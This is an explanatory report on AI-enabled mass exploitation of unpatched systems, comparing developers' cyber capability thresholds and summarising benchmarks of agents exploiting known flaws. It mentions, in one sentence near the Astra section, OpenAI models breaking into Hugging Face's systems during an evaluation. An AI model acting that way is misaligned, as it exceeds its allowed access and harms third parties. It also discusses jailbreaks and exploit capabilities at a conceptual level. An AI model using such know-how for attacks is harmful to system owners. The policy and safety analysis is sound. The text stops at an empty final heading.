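# Mass exploitation of unpatched systems as a basis for AI cyber thresholds

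## Known vulnerabilities, soft targets and capability thresholds

Mass exploitation is the use of one or a few attack methods against many computer systems, which attackers choose because they are vulnerable and not because of who owns them. The method is often old, and a patch for the weakness may have been available for months or years. Attackers now use AI models for parts of this work. This matters to AI developers because they have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of skill, known as capability thresholds. Developers have tied many of their cybersecurity thresholds to breaking into well-defended systems. A model might fall short of that and still be able to break into a very large number of poorly defended ones, and it is an open question whether such a model should also count as catastrophically dangerous.

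### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause harm. An exploit can appear years after the vulnerability it uses.

PHP2Shell is a pair of vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that they had been in the code for more than a decade. One of them, listed as CVE-2026-109618 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, was a mistake in how PHP handled memory. If a web request hit its memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-built internal data behind and later treat it as valid. Where PHP ran inside the Apache web server on default settings, an attacker with no login could use this to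 run their own code on the machine.

A developer first noticed the memory problem in 2024 while fixing an issue found by an outside audit, according to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development. Nobody could find a concrete way to attack it. Each proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking compatibility with older code, and the security team, which worked by consensus, repeatedly started and stopped work on the problem for months. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to run code on PHP servers through the flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day.

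These reports were private, as is normal. The finder tells the maker first, and the two agree on a date for going public so that a fix is ready when attackers hear of the problem. This arrangement held until 20 October, two days before the planned release, when the CVE numbers began to circulate online. The PHP project published its patches on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches, and *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) credits Amazon with recording one. Mass activity began shortly after the patches came out.

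A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) explains the name as the number of days the software's maker has known about the flaw, though usually the maker does not know about it. PHP2Shell was unusual because the PHP team had known of a working attack for 67 days by 17 October. Users still had no fix to install, so anyone who attacked that day was using a zero-day.

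An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability that some systems still have; some papers call it a "one-day". PHP2Shell became an n-day on 21 October. From then on, anyone running a supported version of PHP could patch it. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program can reveal what the maker fixed.

Once a patch is released, protecting systems is mostly up to whoever runs the software. The scanning company Modat counted 4.4 million internet-facing PHP services on the day before the patch. Its *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that about 79% of those whose version it could identify ran branches of PHP that the project no longer supports. According to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, version 8.1 and all older branches get no official fix. Owners of services on those branches can either move to a newer one, which may mean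 rewriting parts of a website, or stay exposed.

Whittaker judged that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments had taken hundreds of websites offline on the day of the patch. Few n-days get that sort of attention. The think tank IAPS notes in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) that hospitals and public utilities often cannot take a system down to update it, and some of their equipment is so old that its maker no longer issues patches.

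This pattern dates back to the early web. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) traced several flaws of the 1990s through incident reports. One was in phf, a small directory-lookup program bundled with popular web servers. Its discoverer published the details on 5 February 1996, and advisories with a fix followed within weeks. In June someone released a script, a ready-made program that carried out the attack. Intrusions did not rise sharply until August, six months after the fix, and they continued until November 1998. The paper treats scripting as a separate stage in the life of a vulnerability because scripts let people with little or no skill carry out the attack. Most of the reported phf intrusions came after the script was released.

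Vulnerabilities do not always follow this order. *Prioritization to Prediction*, by the security research firm Cyentia, covers 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. Only 16% followed the most common sequence of events. By the time the CVE entry appeared, exploit code was available for more than half of the vulnerabilities and a patch for over 80%. Only 6% were exploited at more than 1% of organisations, Cyentia's threshold for widespread exploitation.

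### Soft and hardened targets

How hard a target is depends on what an attacker needs to get in. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), distinguishes between commodity and bespoke capability. Commodity capability consists of tools that anyone with modest skill can download and run, such as scanners for publicly known vulnerabilities. Bespoke capability consists of tools developed for a specific purpose, including zero-day exploits, and requires specialist knowledge.

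A soft target is a system or organisation that an attacker can breach with known methods because it is unpatched, misconfigured or weakly authenticated. A hardened target is patched, well configured and monitored, so known methods normally fail and the attacker needs bespoke tools. Bespoke tools usually become commodity tools once defenders discover them, sometimes within days, so a target can become soft while its owner does nothing. For example, a web server running PHP was much easier to attack in the last week of October 2026 than in the first, although its code had not changed.

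Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh used "hardened" more narrowly, for a system with every security fix installed. They called a system missing even one fix "vulnerable". That definition is easy to apply, but it leaves out too much, because patching is one defence among several and an organisation has many systems, often on the same network, that are patched to different degrees.

| The system | What an attacker needs | How hard it is |
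| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully patched, but its login page faces the internet and the password is common | A list of common passwords | Soft |
| Has a known flaw that anyone on the internet can reach | A public exploit | Soft |
| Has the same flaw, but only machines inside the network can reach it | Some other way into the network first | In between |
| Fully patched, with a second login factor and staff who watch for intruders | A zero-day, or a patient deception of someone with access, and then a way to stay unnoticed | Hardened |

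A fully patched system can still be a soft target. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes how a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably after money, used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. AWS saw no use of any flaw in the firewalls' software. The devices had management pages open to the internet and weak passwords with no second factor, so the attacker would still have got in if every device had been fully up to date.

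The same attacker had much less success with missing patches, which are useful only to an attacker who can reach the flaw and make the exploit work. The attacker's notes, left on an open server, list repeated failures with known vulnerabilities because the victim had patched the service, closed the port (the numbered channel through which a program accepts connections), or ran a version of the operating system that the flaw did not affect.

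Full patching does not make a system safe from everyone. No administrator could have installed a fix for PHP2Shell before 21 October 2026, for example. Hardening makes a system more difficult to break into, which reduces the number of people who can do it.

### How attackers choose their victims

In a targeted intrusion, the attacker wants something from one particular organisation and may spend months preparing. In mass exploitation, the attacker starts with a way in and looks for places where it works. The usual first step is scanning, in which a program contacts huge numbers of internet addresses and notes which responses suggest a possible target. Intruders in the 1990s already scanned blocks of several million machines at a time. The FortiGate attacker scanned for firewall management pages on four ports, then tried commonly reused passwords on whatever responded.

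Mass exploitation sometimes uses new flaws, and targeted intruders sometimes use old ones. Criminals used a zero-day against thousands of organisations at once in the MOVEit attacks of 2023, while the NCSC observed that attackers of every skill level tend to try commodity tools first. The choice of victim and the novelty of the method are still often linked, because a rare exploit quickly loses its value when its owner uses it on everybody.

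How much a good defence matters to an attacker depends on how the attacker chooses victims. Someone who wants the files of one ministry has to deal with that ministry's defences. The FortiGate attacker gave up when a network was well protected and moved on to the next one. AWS concluded that this attacker's advantage lay in efficiency and scale, not technical depth.

The NCSC's view was that a targeted attack often does more damage to its victim because the attacker has tailored it. That compares single victims, so indiscriminate attacks could still do more damage in total. Indiscriminate break-ins can also lead to serious damage for a single victim. In several of the networks behind those firewalls, the attacker took the complete database of user credentials and went after the backup servers, as criminals commonly do to prepare for ransomware (encrypting a victim's files and demanding payment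 to restore them).

### Capability thresholds and their anchors

A frontier safety framework sets out how a developer of the most capable AI models will manage severe risks from them. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member has published such a framework and that all of these frameworks cover cyberattacks.

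Developers can define the thresholds at the core of a framework in several ways. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used to train the model, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A risk threshold sets an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm. This addresses the danger directly, but nobody knows how to estimate risk reliably. An outcome threshold is based on how much the model would help bring about a particular harmful scenario. Most developers use capability thresholds for cyber risk, which are based on what the model can do. These are a compromise, because capabilities are more closely related to danger than compute is and are easier to test than risk.

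To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer gives it hacking problems to solve or tests it in a cyber range, a simulated network where attacks can be tried safely. Testers may also measure uplift, which is what the model adds to an attacker's results beyond what other available tools would give. The Forum advises weighing several kinds of evidence together, but acknowledges that the right combination is still unclear.

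When a model meets a threshold, its developer must test it further or strengthen its safeguards, and in some cases limit its development or release, but need not abandon it. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor and filter what users do with it, or restrict who gets access. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, available only to selected organisations under Project Glasswing. Many frameworks have several tiers, so that lighter measures start well before the risk becomes intolerable.

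A developer has to tie a capability threshold to something concrete, called its anchor, because a phrase like "dangerously good at hacking" is too vague to test. The anchor can be a feat, such as breaking into a fully patched company network that requires a second login factor, or a harm, such as a given amount of economic damage. The Forum found that several frameworks use attacks on well-defended systems as a marker, with words like "hardened" or "patched", and that there is little agreement on what counts as good security practice.

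The choice of anchor can change whether the same results meet a threshold. Suppose a model could do everything the FortiGate attacker did, without human help and against a hundred times as many organisations, but failed whenever it met a competent defender. It would fail every test anchored to hardness, but whether it met a threshold anchored to harm would depend on the total damage from the intrusions.

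A developer could base a capability threshold on how hardened a target the model can breach, on the total harm it could do across many targets, or on both. If it used both, it would have to decide how much damage to soft targets is as serious as the breach of a hardened one.

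## Which targets existing cyber thresholds name

Google DeepMind's first safety framework, published in May 2024, included a threshold for attacks on soft targets, but the company had removed it by September 2025. Other large developers' thresholds mostly require a hardened target or a new vulnerability. Where a threshold requires neither, it is often unclear whether breaking into thousands of unpatched systems would meet it.

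### Google's soft-target threshold

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* had two cyber thresholds, which Google calls critical capability levels. "Cyber autonomy level 1" applied to a model capable of "fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture". "Cyber enablement level 1" applied to a model that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure.

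The autonomy level came close to being a threshold for automated mass exploitation, because opportunistic attackers take whatever victims they find and organisations with a limited security posture are easy targets. It had no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. Google had set its levels by identifying the main ways a model could cause harm and then working out the minimum capabilities a model would need for each. So in May 2024 it considered automated attacks on weak organisations to be one of those main ways.

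Google gave a different reason for each level. For the autonomy level, it wrote that people with limited expertise could already attack poorly defended organisations, but automation would make such attacks much cheaper and allow attackers to carry them out at scale. For the other level, it wrote that severe attacks on important targets still took a lot of expertise, and that a model might help an amateur past the difficult steps. A model could therefore reach the autonomy level without doing anything beyond the ability of a modestly skilled person, because Google's concern there was the cost and number of attacks.

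Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, which took effect on 4 February 2025, kept the autonomy level but broadened it. A model now reached the level if someone could use it to "drastically reduce the cost" of end-to-end attacks on organisations with limited security. Full automation became one example of how that might happen, so a model that left some of the work to a person could now count. The framework also dropped the word "opportunistic", so attacks on a weak organisation that the attacker had picked in advance could count too. Google put no figure on "drastically", although its level for high-impact attacks required costs or resources to fall at least tenfold.

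In Version 2.0, Google also argued that defences might improve as models did, so it was unclear how much harm the theft of such a model would do overall. This counted against expensive protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and Google recommended the second of five security levels in a RAND scheme. It recommended the same level for models that help with high-impact attacks, so it treated the two dangers as about equally serious, at least when deciding how well to guard against theft.

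Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped the autonomy level in version 3.0, on 22 September 2025, and kept one cyber level, "cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches this level if it gives enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google does not explain the removal in the document, and the section on past changes lists only version numbers and dates. The removal may have been a side effect of standardising the thresholds, since version 3.0 uses almost the same wording about expected harm for manipulation and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

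It is unclear whether mass exploitation could still reach the remaining level, because "high impact" could describe either each attack or a campaign as a whole. A model that automates attacks on soft targets could qualify only if the term describes the whole campaign. Expected harm is a total, so ten thousand small break-ins can add up to as much harm as one large one.

The answer matters because Google considers a model that reaches none of its levels an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April 2026, kept the same cyber wording and somewhat strengthened protection for the model's weights. It also introduced a lower tier of "tracked" levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. The old autonomy level would have fitted well there. So far, Google has set tracked levels only for the weapons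 category and for risks from AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), but it says it may add more.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability tiers for severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High capabilities significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, while Critical capabilities create a qualitatively new threat "with no ready precedent". A High model needs strong safeguards before release. If a model is Critical in cyber, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

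OpenAI classifies a model as High in cyber if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

A model that could only automate the FortiGate campaign would not meet the condition about hardened targets, since that attacker gave up on well-protected networks. The condition about vulnerabilities does not require hardened targets, so a model that exploited soft targets could meet it. Whether n-days count depends largely on the word "discovery". Security researchers normally use it for finding a flaw that nobody knew about, which would exclude n-days. It could also mean finding which systems have a known flaw, as attackers do when they scan the internet. "Operationally relevant" fits this looser meaning quite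 well, because an old flaw still present in thousands of systems is very relevant to an attacker.

The word "including" suggests that the two conditions are only examples. A model that removed a bottleneck in another way, such as by managing password guesses against a million login pages, might also count as High.

OpenAI's description of the risk supports the broad reading. The company fears that High models could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by "significantly automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks", which fairly describes automated mass exploitation. But OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes the tier much more narrowly, as the ability to develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to help meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. An attacker who runs old exploits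 against small businesses, with no attempt at stealth, fits neither description.

That explanation dates from December 2025, when OpenAI was planning as though each new model could be High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that models could now run for longer on their own, which OpenAI thought would enable brute-force attacks. These attacks try many possibilities until one works, and they tend to work best against weak defences. OpenAI was therefore worried about more than its summary of the threshold covered.

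OpenAI's framework allows the company to rate a model High for mass exploitation alone, but does not clearly require it to. This makes little difference at present for OpenAI's strongest models, because the company has treated such models as High since February 2026 and they already need the High safeguards. The ambiguity would matter for a cheap model that could reliably run old exploits but could not find new ones.

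The Critical threshold is less ambiguous. A model can reach it by developing working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or by devising and carrying out novel attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI explains this by saying that novel operations are generally the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. "Many" is the threshold's only reference to quantity, and it applies to hardened systems.

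Mass exploitation of soft targets therefore cannot become Critical just by growing. The attacks on phf in the 1990s are ample precedent for the method, so even a vast rise in volume looks like an increase in an existing risk, which is how OpenAI defines High. The specific cyber wording of Critical rules out counting a large enough increase as a new kind of threat, though OpenAI's general definition of Critical could reasonably be read that way.

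OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which had four tiers, explicitly covered known exploits. A model was Medium if it made attackers much more productive, for example more than twice as fast, at tasks such as "developing a known exploit into an attack". OpenAI could deploy Medium models under the framework. A model reached High if it could develop valuable exploits against hardened targets, or carry out whole operations from a detailed plan. OpenAI reasoned that exploits against hardened systems are scarce while weaker ones are already cheap on the exploit market, so a model that finds weak flaws would not solve a real problem for attackers.

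This is the most direct argument for discounting soft targets in any of these frameworks, but it applies only to finding vulnerabilities. In the same document, OpenAI attributed most of the harm to building an exploit and using it against a target, and described executing an attack as a scarce skill. If so, a model that automates execution solves a real problem for attackers even when the exploit is old.

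The 2025 version partly reflects this by making bottlenecks to scaling the test for High, but its Critical threshold moved in the opposite direction. In 2023, one way to reach Critical was to find and exploit zero-days "across all software projects", with no mention of whether they were hardened. The 2025 wording requires fewer systems, but they must be hardened.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, has three tiers for cyber. The upper two largely repeat High and Critical. Tier 1, the lowest, includes models that give material technical help to active operations "using known attack methodologies", such as coordinated campaigns that affect multiple organisations. A model that only assists with mass exploitation would therefore be in Tier 1. A model that fully automates it is harder to place, because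 the Tier 2 examples include scaling up the volume of existing attacks but combine this with technical novelty in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic

The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. The table uses the wording from that collection for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and adds the Google and OpenAI thresholds for comparison.

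| Threshold | Target | Hardness required | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, autonomy level 1 (2024 to September 2025) | Organisations with limited security | None | Only in Google's reasons |
| Google, uplift level 1 (since September 2025) | Any | None, but attacks must be "high impact" | Yes, as total expected harm |
| OpenAI, High | "Reasonably hardened" targets, or any with relevant vulnerabilities | Some, or none | Yes, as bottlenecks to scaling |
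| OpenAI, Critical | Hardened targets, including critical systems | High | "Many" hardened systems in one of two routes |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | A corporate-scale network | High, such as full patching and a second login factor | No |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Popular software that follows best security practice | High, and the flaws must be zero-days | No |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Individuals or companies | None | Yes, but only for fraud and scams |
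| Microsoft, High | Any, including critical infrastructure | None, but attacks must be highly disruptive or destructive | No |
| Microsoft, Critical | Any with major vulnerabilities, or hardened targets | None for low-skilled attackers, high for experts | No |
| Amazon | Any | None, but the vulnerabilities must be new and valuable | No |
| Anthropic, wording of January 2026 | Any | None, but attacks must be sophisticated and destructive | "Extensive" intrusions as an example |
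| Anthropic, policy version 3 (since February 2026) | No formal cyber threshold | – | – |

Amazon's threshold excludes n-days. A model meets it only if it helps a moderately skilled person discover new vulnerabilities and automates their exploitation, so a model that exploited known vulnerabilities on every unpatched server on the internet would not meet it.

Microsoft's Critical level more readily covers soft targets. A model can reach it by giving a low-skilled person meaningful help in identifying and exploiting "major vulnerabilities", which don't have to be new or in a hardened system. A model that let a novice exploit PHP2Shell after the patch was released might qualify. Microsoft would still have to decide how much the model added, since a novice can often download a ready-made exploit, as people did with phf.

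Meta's Cyber 1 is nearly the opposite of Google's old autonomy level. The FortiGate devices had weak passwords and no second login factor, so breaking into any number of them would not be evidence of Cyber 1. Meta's Cyber 3, however, covers widespread economic damage from scams carried out at scale. For this outcome, Meta counts many separate losses together, regardless of how well the victims defend themselves. Anyone who accepts this approach for fraud would need a reason to treat ransomware against ten thousand small firms differently.

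Anthropic's wording in January 2026 covered the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Examples included zero-day exploits, complex malware and extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. The company then rewrote its policy, and version 3.0 took effect on 24 February with no formal cyber threshold. The change notes for later versions, up to 3.3 in May, mention revised thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research, but no new one for cyber (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic still limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, which shows that a developer can hold back a model with strong hacking abilities without a formal cyber threshold. But outsiders then have no stated threshold against which to check the decision.

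### Shared assumptions and open questions

According to the Frontier Model Forum, most of these thresholds describe some version of either a model that enables people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks or a model that carries out attacks from start to finish without human help. Nearly every Forum member also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker. The Forum suggests that developers may need to agree on what "state of the art" security is.

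Because there is no shared definition of "hardened", two developers could test the same model on different "hardened" networks and get opposite results. The test date also matters because a hardened network can become easy to attack within days.

The Forum also lists tasks that could strongly indicate that a model has reached a threshold: attack planning, finding zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining higher privileges inside a system, and attacking a hardened target autonomously. The list does not include exploiting known vulnerabilities on a very large number of systems. This is a little odd, because the Forum warns elsewhere in its report that autonomous models could attack many targets at once and overwhelm defenders. It also recommends that developers study two self-spreading programs, NotPetya and the Morris Worm, when they work out worst-case scenarios.

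Another open question is how to treat cumulative uplift. A model might help one attacker carry out a very large attack, or it might help many novices a little, so that together they upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Most thresholds describe what the model does for a single person or group. A developer can test how much the model helps a few volunteers, but the total damage also depends on how many people would use it this way, which nobody can measure in a laboratory.

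### OpenAI's decision on Astra

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical. The company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical for Astra, which was then unreleased. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the threshold.

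OpenAI drew on benchmarks and on expert-led tests in which Astra attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities and combined them into an exploit that worked as soon as the browser opened an HTML file. The exploit broke out of the sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain web content, and ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to root, the account with full control of the machine.

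These results fit the part of the Critical threshold about zero-day exploits. The examples OpenAI described cover only one browser and one operating system, fewer than the "many" critical systems in the threshold, but OpenAI based its conclusion on the whole investigation. Its summary of the threshold is also slightly looser than the framework, because it refers to exploitation "without a person guiding each step" while the framework requires no human intervention.

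A threshold for hardened targets can also cover some models that are dangerous because of scale, since an exploit for a popular browser can work on a huge number of computers, including well-maintained ones, until their owners install a fix. It is less likely to cover a model that can use old exploits efficiently but cannot find new ones. Astra can presumably do both, but a weaker model might become good at mass exploitation well before it approached Critical.

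The choice of anchor also affected what OpenAI required of its safeguards. OpenAI wrote that the safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems and from carrying out end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. They must also detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. The requirement about malicious users does not cover attacks on soft targets, although some of Astra's general protections should help against them. In tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

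OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened these protections, then judged them sufficient for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first, then expand access for defensive work.

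The framework may change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" it, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described a rewrite already in progress. The Axios title refers to an incident in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI wanted the new version to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment, and to better reflect what future models can do and where they operate, but it did not mention changing which targets count.

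The decision of 1 September still used the 2025 wording. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, explains how the company contains, tests and monitors its models. But as of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework.

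## What AI agents have done with known vulnerabilities in tests

Since 2024, researchers have tested how well AI agents can exploit known vulnerabilities. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser and a command line, that chooses each action based on the result of the last one. The first successful agents could exploit fairly simple flaws that someone had described to them. By December 2026, the best could take over a simulated company network with no human help. Almost every test used one prepared target at a time, so the results are only indirect evidence about attacks on thousands of different systems.

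### The first n-day experiment

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent could exploit 15 n-days in a closed-off environment. All 15 were in open-source software, because the researchers could not rebuild closed products for testing. The software included WordPress plugins and a Python package, and eight of the flaws were officially rated high or critical severity. The agent was only 91 lines of code.

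Given the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none. Two widely used security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, also exploited none, but that comparison is weak. The researchers could not run the tools on several of the flaws, and noted that such scanners cannot exploit vulnerabilities on their own.

Without the description, GPT-4 exploited one flaw out of 15, or 7%. Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it, which is probably right but doesn't fully explain the result. GPT-4 correctly identified five of the 15 vulnerabilities but exploited only one of them. At its earlier success rate, it would have exploited about four. So the description seems to have helped with exploitation too, perhaps because it let the agent commit to one approach. Without it, the agent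 typically chose one type of attack and kept trying variations instead of backtracking.

The 87% success rate is more relevant to mass exploitation, because the description of an n-day is public and an attacker does not have to discover the flaw. The 7% rate is closer to what a zero-day attacker would get, and a developer that tested GPT-4 only on finding new flaws would have found it nearly harmless.

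An average run cost $3.52 and 40% of runs succeeded, so each successful exploit cost $8.80 on average. Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. No human attempted the 15 flaws, so the experiment did not measure whether GPT-4 was cheaper. The $8.80 also excludes the researchers' labour in checking by hand whether each attack had worked.

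The sample was so small that each flaw accounts for almost seven percentage points of the success rate, and GPT-4 exploited only one flaw without descriptions. It cannot have relied mainly on memory, because it exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after its training data ended. But the agent could search the web, and the paper does not report which flaws had public exploit code, so GPT-4 may sometimes have found working code and adapted it.

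The public code weakens the case that GPT-4 could work out an exploit from a short description. It matters less for mass exploitation, because criminals can search the web too, and getting someone else's exploit to work on a particular system is much of the job. But it makes the uplift harder to judge, since a person with the same search results might have succeeded without the model.

### Larger tests of known web flaws

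The same group, at the University of Illinois, next built teams of agents in which supervisors assign tasks to specialists in particular kinds of attack, because a single agent tended to stick with one approach. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) compared this design with two others on 40 critical-severity flaws in web applications, all published within about six weeks in 2024.

An attack counted as successful if it achieved one of eight outcomes, such as reading the server's files, changing its database or logging in as the administrator. A program checked this automatically. Running on GPT-4o and with five attempts at each flaw, the best agents exploited 13% of the flaws without a description and 25% with one. (The paper's introduction gives 13% for the case with descriptions, which conflicts with its own results and conclusion.)

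These scores were far below the earlier 87%, and the reason is unclear. The flaws were different, and each agent had only 30 steps, while one of GPT-4's successful attacks in the earlier experiment took 100. The drop suggests that 87% was not a general success rate for known vulnerabilities.

AutoGPT, one of the three designs, did better without a description of the vulnerability, because it sometimes found an easier flaw than the one the researchers had in mind. In a payroll program, for example, it got in through the login form instead of the page named in the CVE entry, and either route would suit an opportunistic attacker.

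CVE-Bench does not test password guessing, which is a large part of real mass exploitation. Its rules forbade agents from guessing, and its passwords were random strings so that guessing would fail. This makes sense in a test of software vulnerabilities, but it means a model could score zero on CVE-Bench and still be very good at guessing weak passwords, which is how the FortiGate attacker got in.

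Scores then rose quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on 34 of the 40 tasks, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026). The first version of CVE-Bench had validity problems, so the early and late scores are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is too large for those problems to explain most of it.

The software around a model also affects its score. *CyberEvolver* describes an agent that rewrites its own code after failing against a target. Running the original agent 16 times instead of four raised its success rate by only 1.4% on average. The self-rewriting agent beat those 16 runs by 13.6% and used fewer tokens (the units of text that models process). With the open model Kimi K2.5, it solved 37.5% of CVE-Bench without descriptions of the vulnerabilities. A developer that tests its model with a basic agent may therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with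 the same model.

Other researchers have automated the reproduction of known flaws, usually by making the software crash to show that the flaw exists. The CyberGym benchmark covers 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 projects. In Patch-to-PoC, language models produced crashes for 56% of the Linux kernel flaws tested. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) criticise benchmarks that treat a crash as success, because an attacker who wants data or control still has most of the work to do.

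A 2025 study of 80 web vulnerabilities found that agents succeeded on simple libraries but failed on complex services. A library is code that other programs use, and a few lines of code are often enough to test it. A service may need a database, a valid login and the right settings before anyone can reach the flaw. Organisations mostly expose services to the internet, so the failures are more relevant to mass exploitation than the successes. Newer models have probably overcome much of this difficulty, since they can work through networks of many machines.

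### Known flaws in hardened software

A known vulnerability can still be very hard to exploit. Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome and several other browsers that runs JavaScript. V8 has several layers of protection designed to make its flaws useless to attackers, and the researchers left them all on. The agent received a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, which is roughly what an attacker has on the day a fix comes out. It had up to 300 turns to build an exploit, with three attempts per flaw.

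ExploitBench divides exploitation into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code, through causing a crash, to running the attacker's own code. The grading program generates new random values each time, so a model cannot pass by printing a memorized answer.

All nine models reached the faulty code in nearly every case, but they differed greatly in what they could do next. Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 24 of the 41 flaws but never ran its own code. Claude Mythos Preview ran its own code using 18 of the flaws. Of the eight models available to the public, only GPT-5.5 did this, with one flaw, and only when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. If the test had measured only whether models could cause a crash, Opus 4.7 would have looked about two-thirds as capable as Mythos Preview.

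Mythos Preview cost about $204 per run. At three runs per flaw, that comes to roughly $1,400 for each flaw it exploited, compared with the $8.80 that Fang and colleagues calculated for GPT-4 on much easier software. The $1,400 is still well below the $10,000 Google offers to the first researcher who produces a working exploit for one of these V8 flaws.

These results suggest that a known flaw does not always make a system a soft target. An out-of-date browser has a flaw that anyone can read about, but its other protections keep out most attackers until someone publishes a working exploit. After that, the browser is a soft target. A model that could reliably write such exploits would give owners less time to update, and attackers could then use the exploits without access to the model.

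*ExploitGym* covers more kinds of software, with 898 tasks built from flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 tasks (about 17%) and GPT-5.5 for 120 (about 13%). The paper also varied the protections to measure the effect of each one, and found that common defences lowered the success rate but did not bring it to zero.

In September 2026, four months after ExploitBench came out, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned that the flaws or their exploits might have been in Astra's training data. The same concern applies to the earlier results because all the flaws were public, as The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* points out. However, memorization cannot explain everything, since Lee, who read the Mythos Preview transcripts, told The Decoder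 that the model had reproduced one vulnerability that human researchers had failed to reproduce for over a year.

OpenAI dealt with the problem by building a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did and used far fewer tokens, so its high score on the original test was not just a product of memory. Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit. This shows that a test of known flaws can end up testing whether a model can find new ones, because a strong enough model may not stick to the flaw it was given.

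### Attacks inside simulated networks

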